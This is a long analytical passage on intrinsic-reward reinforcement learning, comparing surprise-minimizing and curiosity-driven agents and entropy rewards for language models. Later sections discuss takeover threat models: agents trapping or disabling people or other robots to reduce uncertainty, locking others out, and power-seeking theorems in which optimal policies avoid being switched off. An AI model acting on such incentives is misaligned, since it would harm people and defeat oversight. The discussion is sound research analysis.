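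Even with the tag action, IC2 was slow to gain control in the large TwoRoom. It stopped 58% of the particles, but the entropy of their positions over the episode was 3.13, compared with 3.32 for the agents that stopped none and 1.02 for the oracle. One likely reason is that IC2 often stopped the particles late, after they had visited many cells.

The IC2 policy receives the current belief but not the running average, although the reward depends on both. SMiRL's policy, by contrast, receives the parameters of its density model. An IC2 policy that also received the average might do better.

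Later research has developed parts of this approach separately. Furutanpey and Dustdar assume that their agent sees the whole state, so the agent in their test can't do anything equivalent to looking away.

Work on world models supports using a curious agent to collect data. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) trains an agent to seek situations where the world model is uncertain. Further training on this agent's data made the model's predicted images sharper and more responsive to actions than training on a random agent's data alone. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes models that hardly respond to actions when data is scarce, and reports that most ways of collecting data stop improving the simulation long before it is good enough for the task. A model that hardly responds to actions could include the particles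 in TwoRoom and still fail to predict the effect of tagging them.

Curious policies cause practical problems on real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes the ideal policy as one that chooses the actions that most reduce the model's uncertainty, but warns that rewarding a policy for this can be unstable while a robot is running. The model needs frequent updates, and each update changes the reward, which makes the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. *PlayWorld* instead had the robot carry out a wide variety of behaviors, which gave broad coverage without measuring uncertainty.

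Another way to keep an agent from watching indefinitely is to phase out its reward for information. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) does this in a game played over several matches. The agent receives a bonus when it becomes more certain about hidden parameters and relic locations, and the weight of that bonus falls linearly across matches. This gives the task reward more influence in later matches, but an agent with no task would need some other reason to act on what it has learned.

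## Experiments: agents that both seek and reduce surprise

IC2's curious policy only collected data, and a separate policy chose how to respond to the particles. In four other designs, both drives control the same agent. The designs differ in what determines which drive is in control: an opponent, a fixed schedule, a measurement of entropy, or how much the agent still has to learn. Each study also ran agents with only one of the drives, so together these studies come closest to a direct comparison of the two.

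### Two policies in one body

In Adversarial Surprise, designed by Fickinger and colleagues, two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy minimizes surprise using SMiRL's reward, computed from observations. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of the total reward Control receives on its next turn. Explore gets no reward for what it observes during its own turn, so it does well only by leaving the agent somewhere that Control can't reduce surprise before its turn ends.

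Control's surprise counts only in the second half of its turn, so it can pass through unfamiliar places on the way to a predictable one. Suppose a turn lasts 32 steps and Explore stops in front of the random eight-bit screen. If Control escapes within 16 steps, Explore earns nothing from the screen. If Control takes 20 steps, four noisy steps count and Explore earns about 32 bits. Explore therefore looks for noise that Control can't escape quickly.

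Fickinger and colleagues give a theorem about how much of the environment this contest covers. Under its assumptions, every state lies within $T$ steps of some state the agent visits, where $T$ is the length of Control's turn. The theorem assumes, as their formula for noisy rooms did, that each observation can come from only one state. It also assumes that from any state the agent can reach one of the least noisy states in exactly $T$ steps, with certainty, and that the return trip takes no more than $T$ steps.

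The argument relies on splitting observation entropy into average noise and state entropy. If Control always ends its turn in a quiet state, the noise term is constant. Explore can then raise observation entropy only by varying which quiet state Control ends up in, which spreads the agent over the environment.

The assumption about quiet states is strong. It fails, for example, when a monster's random moves are part of the state, because the agent then can't reach any particular state with certainty. The conclusion is also weaker than a guarantee of full exploration, since 32 steps may be enough to cross several rooms.

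The proof also seems to have a gap. It doesn't account for Control lowering entropy by ending in the *same* quiet state every time. In a corridor of five silent cells, where each turn is one step and the agent may stay put, Control can always finish in the second or fourth cell, so Explore can never force more than 1 bit of entropy. Explore gets that bit by starting Control at each end half the time, and Control does no worse by staying where it starts. Control's turns then end only at the two ends, each two steps from the middle cell, although $T$ is one. A looser guarantee may still hold.

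Fickinger and colleagues tested Adversarial Surprise in generated grids of four rooms, some empty and some full of lights that changed colour at random. The agent could see only a small part of the grid at a time. Adversarial Surprise visited all four rooms during training, and it visited more rooms per episode than any competing method. RND learned more slowly and explored less thoroughly. SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. In asymmetric self-play, a policy called Alice does something and a policy called Bob has to repeat or undo it. This method also did worse, because Alice could easily produce random scenes that Bob could not reproduce.

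The researchers then trained agents in four Atari games (Assault, Berzerk, Freeway and Space Invaders) without using the game score, which they measured afterwards. Adversarial Surprise scored highest in three of the four. According to the results caption, the error bars cover five runs, but according to the appendix, the researchers ran each method six times and compared the best three runs. The scores therefore show how each method performs when training goes well, and the error bars understate how much results vary between runs.

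SMiRL's good result in Freeway also conflicts with later work. Fickinger and colleagues explain that low entropy in this game is associated with not being hit by cars. But Hugessen and colleagues found that a surprise minimizer scored zero in the same game, where an agent can also avoid the cars by never stepping onto the road. The two teams used different learning algorithms and prepared the images differently. If such details can make the difference between a good score and zero, neither score is much evidence about surprise minimization itself.

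### A locked door and a switch

Two smaller tests are directly relevant to control. In the first, a door separates a dark room from a noisy one, and the agent starts in the noisy room with the door open. Control acts for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control again.

Early in training, the agent moves at random. Control then learns to find the door and enter the dark room on its first turn. Explore learns to go back out, to the point farthest from the door, so that Control can't return before its surprise starts to count. Control responds by locking the door on its first turn, which makes it harder for Explore to get out.

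Control changes the environment by locking a door, and it does so to prepare for a turn that is still 32 steps away. But the lights behind the door keep changing, so the agent controls the door and only hides from the noise. Control needs the lock only because the agent's other policy could take the agent back out of the dark room. A surprise minimizer acting alone would have no reason to lock the door, because nothing would take it out of the dark room once it was there. Competition between the two policies made hiding harder, which led Control to learn a more elaborate way to hide.

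The second test, which the curiosity experiments lacked, uses a similar environment with a switch that stops the lights from changing. Fickinger and colleagues counted how often each agent used the switch. SMiRL and Adversarial Surprise learned to press it and did so about equally often, while RND and asymmetric self-play never learned to.

This is direct evidence that the drives differ as the theory predicts. RND doesn't reward an agent for making the room calmer. In self-play, stopping the lights would only make Bob's job easier, so Alice has a reason to leave them on. The result also shows that the contest wasn't needed to get agents to the switch, since plain surprise minimization led them there just as often.

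Adversarial Surprise outperformed SMiRL only when the researchers reset the density model after each pair of turns instead of after each episode. They suggest that resetting it removes any reward for returning to observations from earlier in the episode, so the Control policy has to reduce surprise immediately.

The number of presses is an awkward measure because the switches in these grids can start the lights as well as stop them. If Explore turns the lights back on, Control has to stop them again, and the count rises even though the room is no calmer. The share of time with the lights stopped would be more informative. Fickinger and colleagues also don't specify whether this version still had a dark room. If it did, SMiRL chose the switch at least some of the time when it could have hidden there, which no other experiment has shown so plainly. Otherwise, pressing the switch was its only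 way to reduce surprise.

### One network on a timetable

*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaced the contest with a schedule in which the agent seeks surprise for half of each episode and reduces it for the other half. The agent is a single network that receives the state and a list of 64 numbers. Different lists produce different behaviours, called skills. Lists of numbers between 0 and 1 produce skills that seek surprise, and lists of numbers between −1 and 0 produce skills that reduce it.

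The reward measures how far a transition lies from its nearest neighbours among other recent transitions. If $R$ is the average distance, in a space of learned features, the reward is

$$r=\pm\log(1+R),$$

with a plus sign for the seeking skills and a minus sign for the calming ones. With only the plus sign, the method is an earlier one called CIC (contrastive intrinsic control). Simply adding the two rewards together would be pointless, since they would cancel. Keeping them apart by skill lets one network learn both, and when the researchers gave both rewards to the same set of skills, performance dropped sharply.

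Tests of the method used a benchmark of 12 tasks for a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged walker and robot arm. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task and then for 100,000 steps with a task reward, with 12 runs per task. The mixture had the highest average score on eight tasks. On a combined measure that ignores the best and worst quarter of runs, it scored 6% higher than CIC, the runner-up.

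These are good results for a method of preparing agents to learn tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about control. The robots' world has fixed, deterministic rules and nothing changes unless the robot acts, so there is no disturbance to control and a surprise minimizer can succeed by lying still.

The results in the appendix suggest that most of the performance came from the seeking skills. Before any training on the task reward, they scored 370 at running with the four-legged robot, compared with 45 for the calming skills, and 767 at standing, compared with 110. On the two-legged robot, spending 60% of the time on seeking surprise instead of 50% raised the running score from 531 to 599. The calming skills also seem to have helped, since CIC, which has none, scored only 541 at jumping with the four-legged robot, while the mixture scored 674. The experiments don't establish why, but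 holding still for half an episode may simply give the network useful practice at balancing.

Zhao and colleagues also added random noise to 30% of the robot's actions. CIC's performance fell, while the mixture's hardly changed. The robot couldn't remove the noise, so this tested robustness. In Doom's DefendTheLine and TakeCover levels, the mixture scored 10% and 23% higher than a version with only the calming reward. Both agents had by then trained on the game's own reward, and we can't tell from the scores whether either had learned to stop the monsters or just to dodge.

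On the same benchmark, Adversarial Surprise mostly loses its advantage over RND. RND scored higher on all four tasks with the four-legged robot, for example 581 against 353 at walking, while the better of the two adversarial policies scored higher on all four tasks with the arm. Adversarial Surprise was designed for environments where noise distracts other methods, and these robot tasks have no such noise.

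A fixed schedule switches drives regardless of what is happening around the agent. Zhao and colleagues tried switching whenever the agent's estimates of future reward became uncertain. This raised the four-legged robot's walking score from 635 to 758 but lowered its standing score from 911 to 869. The uncertainty threshold also needed tuning, so they left this rule out of the main method.

### Letting entropy choose the direction

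S-Adapt, by Hugessen and colleagues, chooses at the start of each episode whether to reduce or seek surprise. It treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which the agent has to learn which of two options gives better results by trying both. One option gives SMiRL's reward for the whole episode, and the other gives the same reward with its sign reversed.

The payoff has to come from something other than the reward, since the two rewards aren't comparable. Hugessen and colleagues use the entropy of the states in the episode, $H$, and compare it with the entropy under random actions:

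$$f=\left|\frac{H-H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|.$$

The reasoning is that a random policy can't respond to anything, so an agent whose entropy ends up far from the random level must be exerting control. The bandit therefore favors whichever direction moves entropy further from that level.

The main tests used a static maze, the Butterflies game in two sizes, and Tetris. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per method. The surprise maximizer here is the agent with the reversed reward.

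| Environment | Surprise minimizer | Surprise maximizer | Direction S-Adapt settled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Stood still | Reached the goal | Maximizing |
| Butterflies, 10 by 10 | Caught most of them | Avoided them | Maximizing |
| Butterflies, 32 by 32 | Caught them | Avoided them | Minimizing |
| Tetris | Survived the whole episode | Did not solve the game | Minimizing |

In Tetris, agents learned to play better by minimizing surprise than by training on the game's own penalty for losing. In the large Butterflies grid, S-Adapt caught more than half of the butterflies without any reward for doing so. These two results show an agent learning for itself that it should reduce surprise in its environment, a choice SMiRL's designers had to make in advance.

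The bandit was less successful in games that were not chosen for their entropy. In MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, S-Adapt reliably found whether it could change entropy more by increasing or decreasing it. Pursuing the larger change led to good play in Freeway and similar success in Breakout, but did not help in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, where entropy has little to do with the score.

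In the full Atari version of Freeway, S-Adapt scored slightly higher than the surprise maximizer. According to the project page by Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, one agent lowers its entropy by not moving, another raises it by moving up and down, and S-Adapt behaves much like the second but crosses the road more successfully.

The payoff is a flawed measure of control because it counts an increase in entropy as much as an equal decrease. Suppose random actions give an entropy of 10 nats, catching butterflies lowers it to 8, and avoiding them raises it to 13. The payoffs are 0.2 for catching and 0.3 for avoiding, so the bandit chooses to avoid the butterflies.

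In the small grid, even a random walker caught most of the butterflies by accident, so its entropy was already low and catching the rest would have reduced it only a little. S-Adapt settled on maximizing surprise and avoided them. Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies in the large grid. S-Adapt again learned to avoid them when there were many, and caught nearly all of them when there were very few. At intermediate numbers, it switched back and forth. Catching butterflies takes the same skill in every case, but whether S-Adapt is rewarded for it depends on how many a random agent would catch by accident.

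The Maze result shows another problem. Nothing in the maze moves except the agent, so all of the extra entropy came from its own position, which was the only thing it controlled. A payoff that excluded the agent's body from the state would avoid this problem, but it would give the bandit no guidance in a static maze.

### Information gain with a penalty for noise

Furutanpey and Dustdar reward their agent, PRIME, for information gain about the model's parameters, minus a penalty for irreducible noise. PRIME needs no opponent, schedule or bandit, because the balance between the two parts is supposed to shift by itself as the agent learns.

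In the experiments, a count stands in for the information gain. If the agent has taken action $a$ in situation $s$ a total of $N$ times, the bonus is

$$0.405\,\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right).$$

It is about 0.23 the first time and 0.004 after 99 tries. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the estimated noise. A "gate" reduces or removes the penalty if the next four steps are expected to bring enough novelty, so that the agent can cross a noisy area to reach something new.

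Furutanpey and Dustdar compared PRIME with competing methods in the same small maze and butterfly grid where they tested SMiRL. Episodes last 100 steps. The butterfly grid starts with six butterflies, and those caught don't come back. Each run is scored on its best 20 consecutive episodes, and the table averages these scores over 15 runs. The middle column shows the average number of butterflies caught per episode, and the last shows the share of episodes in which the agent reached the maze's exit.

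| Agent | Butterflies caught, whole run | Butterflies caught, best stretch | Maze exit reached, best stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | – | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

PRIME caught more butterflies than any other agent without a task reward, and it also learned the maze. The agent rewarded for disagreement between networks solved the maze but caught fewer butterflies than a random walk.

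The best-stretch figures overstate every agent's performance, because the best of many noisy averages is partly luck. A random walker's best 20-episode stretch out of 2,500 episodes would average around 3, about the same as the disagreement agent's. SMiRL's 3.94 is well above that, so it had apparently begun to learn to catch butterflies. This supports the view that its low overall average comes from a short training run.

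Success in the maze did not last either. Over the final 20 episodes, PRIME reached the exit only 4% of the time, and every other agent without a task reward collapsed similarly. Furutanpey and Dustdar predicted this, because the exit is just another familiar cell once the maze holds nothing new, and in a maze without noise there is nothing to penalize. They recommend saving the agent at its peak and training it on a task from there, but for an agent meant to run without a task, the collapse matters more than the peak.

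The catches don't show that PRIME sought calm, because each catch also brought novelty. PRIME's count records the agent's row, column and action and the number of butterflies left, but not where the butterflies are. Each catch therefore moves the agent to another set of up to 500 combinations of cell and action, many of which it has rarely or never tried. The number left is six minus the score, so although the designers didn't reward catching, they made every new score a source of novelty. They say this was the main thing that drew the agent towards butterflies.

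Leaving out the positions is better justified, because the butterflies move by a fixed random rule and the agent learns nothing about how the game works from where they are. But a person still has to know which changes are noise and which are worth counting, and telling those apart is the hard part of the noisy-TV problem.

The noise penalty probably contributed very little. Late in Butterflies training, the average noise estimate implies a penalty of at most about 0.002 per step, even with the gate disabled, while the novelty bonus was still about 0.006. Disabling the gate lowered the average catch from 3.47 to 3.34. The experiments don't include a version without the penalty, which would have shown whether it had any effect. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that neither game tests whether the agent actively avoids noise.

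### Why RND did well on both tasks

The case for combining the two drives rests on the idea that each fails where the other succeeds, which Hugessen and colleagues demonstrated with Maze and Butterflies. But in 2026, RND, using the same standard settings in both games, always reached the exit in its best stretch and caught more butterflies than the surprise minimizer. Elmoznino and colleagues' broader claim that noisy regions are a reliable source of both surprise and novelty would suggest instead that a novelty seeker would keep the butterflies flying.

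The most important difference is probably the choice of curious agent. Hugessen and colleagues used SMiRL's reversed reward to represent curiosity in general and never tested RND. The reversed reward depends only on the current episode, so a fluttering butterfly is as surprising in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first, and the agent does best to leave it alone. RND measures novelty against everything it has trained on, so a grid with few butterflies left counts as novel.

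The games weren't identical either. Furutanpey and Dustdar built theirs to match the small 2024 version, but a random walker caught most of the butterflies in the 2024 game and only 2.29 of six in theirs. The 2026 game therefore left a learned policy more room to improve on chance. The newer agents also had only a fortieth of the training.

One of Furutanpey and Dustdar's two explanations is that the noise runs out, because caught butterflies don't return. This can only be part of the answer, because RND caught an average of 3.26 butterflies per episode, so nearly three were usually still moving at the end.

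The other explanation, for which they cite *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is that prediction error tracks information gain when noise is about equally strong everywhere. That argument suits agents that predict the next state, which RND does not do. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also points out that nobody has a clear rule for how fast RND's reward shrinks with repeated visits.

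The disagreement agent does predict next states, and it behaved much more as the older view would suggest. It mastered the maze and left the butterflies alone. The 2026 results therefore limit the view that curiosity and calming suit different environments, since it doesn't hold for every kind of curious agent, but they don't overturn it.

RND's success may also be temporary. Emptier grids are novel at first because the agent seldom reaches them, but there are only 100 ways to place one butterfly on a 100-cell grid, so the agent could soon see them all. There are about 1.2 billion ways to place six butterflies in separate cells, too many for the agent ever to see. Unless RND's predictor learns to treat all full grids alike, they will eventually be the only source of novelty left, and the agent will have a reason to stop catching butterflies.

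That would fit what happened in the four-room grids, where the lights never stopped changing and RND did get distracted. It would also fit Hou and colleagues' finding that many curious agents leave a noisy TV only after a long time, since an agent's response to noise would then depend on when in training it is measured. Running RND on the butterfly grid for the full 10 million steps would test the prediction. A second version, in which new butterflies replace those caught, would show what RND does when it can reduce the noise but never eliminate it.

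## Whether the results carry over to more capable systems

If forty times more training could reverse how RND treats butterflies, results from small grids alone are weak evidence about much larger systems. The most capable systems now trained with reinforcement learning are language models, and since 2025 researchers have given some of them intrinsic rewards. These rewards measure something different from SMiRL's or RND's, so the results need careful interpretation.

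### Language models rewarded for certainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. The usual reward for a maths problem depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. A certainty reward needs no key, because it depends only on how strongly the model favors the tokens it writes.

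Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested two such rewards. If $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the policy, they are

$$r_{\text{sequence}}=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t}),\qquad r_{\text{token}}=-\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big).$$

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The sequence reward for this step is −0.11 nats if the model writes the likely token and −2.30 if it writes the unlikely one. The token reward is −0.33 either way, because it penalizes only the model's uncertainty before it picks a token. Both rewards average −0.33, but they reinforce different responses.

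The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 35,000 maths and 25,000 coding questions without answers. On most tests, the models did about as well as those trained by standard reinforcement learning with answers, and on a few they did better. Two other versions used no reward. One adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the entropy of its responses, and the other left the weights unchanged and sharpened the model's probabilities as it answered. Using this last method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on a test of scientific programming.

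Similar methods differ in what the model has to be certain about. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimizes entropy over meanings, so differently worded answers count as the same if they agree. If six of eight answers share one meaning and the other two share another, the entropy is 0.56 nats. Minimizing this entropy raised a Qwen model's accuracy on maths tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. Where in a response the model is certain also matters. In experiments with Qwen and Mistral models, lower entropy near the end of a response, especially in the final answer, went with higher accuracy, while entropy in the early tokens had little connection to accuracy.

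Rewarding a model for certainty can improve its accuracy only if the model is usually right when it is certain. If most of its answers agree on a mistake, the reward makes that mistake more likely. Agarwal and colleagues found smaller gains on maths with a Llama model, which may have been less capable at the start, and no gains on predicting individual people's values.

These rewards also have a dark-room problem. Both sums are at most zero and each additional token can only lower them, so a model that was certain to end its response immediately would get the maximum reward. SMiRL's Doom agents had the same incentive to die early. Agarwal and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original model and used results on a validation set to decide when to stop training. They report that training converged on large datasets, but because of these precautions, their good results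 don't show where the reward alone would eventually lead.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in maths, logic and coding from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data they had cleared of test questions, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. Since one example can't teach a model much mathematics, the training must mainly have brought out abilities the model already had.

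Raising entropy can also improve reasoning scores. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* describes an earlier experiment in which training a small Qwen model only to increase its entropy improved its score on a set of 500 maths problems by 27.4%. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this kind of training doesn't converge and the policy eventually collapses. Still, if either raising or lowering entropy can improve the score at first, the improvement is poor evidence that certainty itself makes a model reason better.

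### Certainty about oneself and surprise about the world

The difference between these rewards and surprise minimization becomes clear if the entropy of a whole episode is split into two sums. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_t$ is what the environment returns, then

$$H(\text{episode})=\sum_t H(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t H(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

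The first sum measures how undecided the agent is about its own actions, and a certainty reward lowers it. The second measures how unpredictable the environment's responses are, and the agent has to lower it to control the environment.

When a language model answers a maths question without tools, the second sum is zero because only the text it writes changes, so there is no disturbance for it to stop. In the room example, an agent that always watches the running screen has no uncertainty about its own actions but still faces 8 bits of unpredictability at every step.

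A model that searches the web or runs programs does get unpredictable responses. If some responses left it unsure what to do next, a certainty reward might teach it to avoid or ignore them. Both possibilities are guesses that would have to be tested in experiments with tools. The maths results can't support either, and they can't show that a model trained for certainty would try to make its surroundings more predictable.

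Curiosity bonuses for language models have a similar limit. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, adds two bonuses to the usual reward for right answers. The first is based on the perplexity of the model's response, which is $e$ raised to the average surprise per token. If the model gives each token in the response a probability of ½, the perplexity is 2. The second bonus is the disagreement among several predictions of the response's score.

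The aim is to stop the model from settling too soon on one way of solving problems. The paper's analysis shows that the perplexity bonus discourages confident mistakes most and favors variety among correct answers. The gain on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, was about 3 points, or roughly one problem. The paper also describes a "calibration collapse" under ordinary training, in which the model's confidence stops tracking whether its answers are right.

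The perplexity bonus rewards the model for writing text to which it assigned low probability, a form of curiosity about its own output. The disagreement bonus is closer to the ensemble methods used in mazes, but it measures how much the networks differ in predicting a score rather than in predicting how the world works. Neither bonus shows what a curious language model would do to an environment it could change.

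A test could give a model a computer on which another program keeps sending random messages, and let the model mute that program or shut it down. Training would reward the model either for surprising output from the computer or for predictable output. Researchers could then count how often the model leaves the messages running, mutes them or shuts down the program, and compare these counts with those from the same model before training.

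### The warning about robots and living things

In their discussion of future work, Rhinehart and colleagues warn about deploying agents like theirs more widely. If several robots with these rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. They add that without safeguards, a robot among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would better avoid future uncertainty.

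Applying these results to more capable systems is an extrapolation. The nearest evidence is that the IC2 agent learned to shoot monsters in Doom, where it could only turn and shoot. The argument applies to people only if they are hard to predict, the system can control them, and hiding from them is a worse option than controlling them.

People are in many respects hard for current systems to predict, but a more capable system should predict them better. Whether this protects people from being controlled depends on the reward. Suppose a neighbour moves around four places on a regular timetable. An agent rewarded for certainty about the current state loses nothing, because it always knows where the neighbour is. Under niche creation, which penalizes changing beliefs, the agent loses 2 bits per step, the same as if the neighbour moved at random. Better prediction therefore removes the motive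 to control the neighbour only under the first reward.

The same example weakens the hope for cooperation. The niche-creation agent gains nothing from a neighbour who agrees to be punctual, only from one who agrees to stay put. But people also prevent surprises by repairing machines and keeping the power on, and a robot that depended on them could face more disorder without them.

In TwoRoom, one action stopped a particle forever, but people can resist being controlled, and a failed attempt may leave them less predictable than before. Suppose a neighbour moves at random, which causes the agent 2 bits of surprise per step, and trying to confine the neighbour would cause 50 bits once. If confinement always worked, the agent would make up for the 50 bits after 25 steps. If it works half the time, and a failure doubles the neighbour's unpredictability to 4 bits per step, the expected surprise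 afterwards is still 2 bits per step. The agent then never makes up for the 50 bits and does better to leave the neighbour alone. If the chance of success rises to 90%, the expected surprise falls to 0.4 bits per step, and the agent makes up for the 50 bits after about 31 steps.

The reward is the same in these cases, so a weak system's restraint is not good evidence of how a stronger system would behave.

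Greater capability also makes hiding easier. A capable system could seal itself in a quiet room, filter its camera images or, like the ideal agents with a delusion box, replace its observations altogether. If its reward depends only on its observations, hiding works as well as confining the neighbour. Niche creation prevents this in principle, because an agent that remembers the neighbour still loses reward for not knowing where the neighbour is.

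Rhinehart and colleagues describe how, in Doom, the niche-creation agent tended to shoot the monsters in view at the start and then turn left and right over the area it had just cleared, so that it saw as few other monsters as possible. Although the formula for this agent's reward best supports the warning, in practice the agent controlled a small area and looked away from the rest.

Hiding doesn't fully remove the motive to control others, though, because they may still get in. The Control policy of Fickinger and colleagues learned to lock the door of its dark room when another policy kept taking the agent out. A system that hid from people might have a similar reason to keep them out, and perhaps to disable whatever could reach it.

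Whether several robots would come into conflict is less clear than the warning suggests. Two robots that both minimize surprise can each stand still, which keeps the other's surroundings calm. Conflict becomes more likely if one has to move about to reach power or repairs, or if neither can reliably predict that the other will stay still. Rhinehart and colleagues ran no experiment with two agents. An experiment in TwoRoom with two agents that can freeze each other would be a simple way to test this.

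### The hope that curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk argued for the opposite conclusion about curiosity when he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. He thought a "maximally curious" and truthful AI would probably be the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than people.

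The writer Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander noted that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering as interesting as their happiness, or make half of them suffer to have a control group. It might learn what it wanted from a few thousand dissections and then run simulations, which could take fewer resources than maintaining a society. It would also move on to another subject once it understood human flourishing.

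The earlier formula for information gain supports this last point. It gives $k/2n$ nats for one more observation of something with $k$ parameters after $n$ observations. Suppose people take a million parameters to describe and the agent has observed them ten million times. One more observation would bring 0.05 nats. A simpler subject with a thousand parameters, observed five thousand times, would bring 0.1. The agent would turn to the simpler subject even though people are a thousand times more complicated and it hasn't finished learning about them.

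Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many goals would produce the same behaviour during training. One of his examples is a system whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might destroy the solar system, because an empty one holds no unknown facts. That goal is closer to the certainty reward than to information gain. In another example, a system that values complexity replaces people with random noise, which is even more complex.

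The random-noise example is the noisy-TV problem on a larger scale. Any recognizable scene with people in it is more predictable than pure noise, so an agent that maximizes surprise should prefer the noise, as Bhaskara and Wang's prediction-error agent did.

Experiments with moving objects give some support to both sides. The agent rewarded for information gain about the hidden state left the Doom monsters alive and watched them, much as Musk would hope, while the RND agent removed butterflies, probably for the novelty. A curious agent may preserve the objects it finds interesting or remove them to see what happens, depending on how its reward defines curiosity. These objects can't suffer or fight back, so the experiments show only that both outcomes are possible.

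Alexander prefers AI systems that follow orders, partly because people can tell them to stop. If people ordered a system to be curious and it began to harm them, they could withdraw the order. A system with curiosity as its own final goal would have no such reason to obey.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that even an AI that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. It also cites xAI's model Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after it was told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. That incident shows that an instruction to be truthful can have unintended results, but it doesn't test a curiosity reward, because the instruction was text and contained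 no measure of novelty or learning.

Musk still makes this argument. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) dates to August 2026, he doubted that people could control digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence. He compared people's future to that of chimpanzees, whom humans mostly leave alone in the forest. An edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), also gives his reason, that a growing civilization on several planets would give a curious AI more to study than a lifeless universe would.

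The chimpanzee comparison also weakens the hope that a curious AI would preserve people. People find chimpanzees fascinating, yet wild chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Few of those people bear chimpanzees any ill will. An AI's curiosity about people would have to outweigh its other uses for the land and energy they need.

In December 2026 Musk suggested a different goal for an AI, maximizing the overall freedom of action of all humanity, according to 虎嗅's translation of an interview with the magazine Tablet. Unlike a curiosity reward, this goal refers to people, and it resembles empowerment measured for them instead of for the agent. But it leaves open how to add up their freedom. If their empowerment is summed, ten people who can each bring about four different outcomes (2 bits each) have the same total, 20 bits, as twenty people who can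 each bring about only two (1 bit each).

### What the power-seeking theorems cover

A more general argument holds that a capable agent will seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with almost anything. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) put part of this into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the average value an agent could achieve from it, over many possible reward functions $R$:

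$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest expected total reward from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no choice about being in its current state. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose an agent can go left and be switched off forever, or go right to a hall with three doors, each leading to a different room where it stays. If the rewards for being off and for the three rooms are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of ½. The hall has a power of ¾, because the highest of three such rewards is ¾ on average.

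The theorems don't depend on such a neat distribution. Any four different reward values can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value on the right, so a patient agent goes right in three-quarters of them. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for environments with a certain symmetry, where the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow the other. In many of these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off.

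"Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, not the probability that a particular designer's reward will have this effect. Once the reward is known, one can work out what it favors without the count. A surprise minimizer in this example, with a density model that starts fresh, does equally well in any state that stays constant, including the off state if the agent keeps collecting its reward there, so it has no reason to go right.

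The theorems also assume that the reward for each state is fixed and that the agent sees the whole state. SMiRL's reward is fixed only if the state includes the density model's parameters and the time step, and the theorems' count of reward functions then includes many that are unrelated to surprise. For example, an agent that can choose among three rooms at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible histories, while an agent that is switched off has one. If every assignment of rewards to whole histories counts equally, nearly all of them favor staying on. Surprise minimization is an exception because no history scores better than a constant one, which an agent gets by being off.

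Curious agents pose a different problem because their rewards also depend on a model that keeps learning across episodes. For any one version of the model, the reward is a fixed function and could be among those the theorem covers. But an optimal policy for that version may work badly for the agent, because the reward for visiting a room disappears as soon as the agent has explored it.

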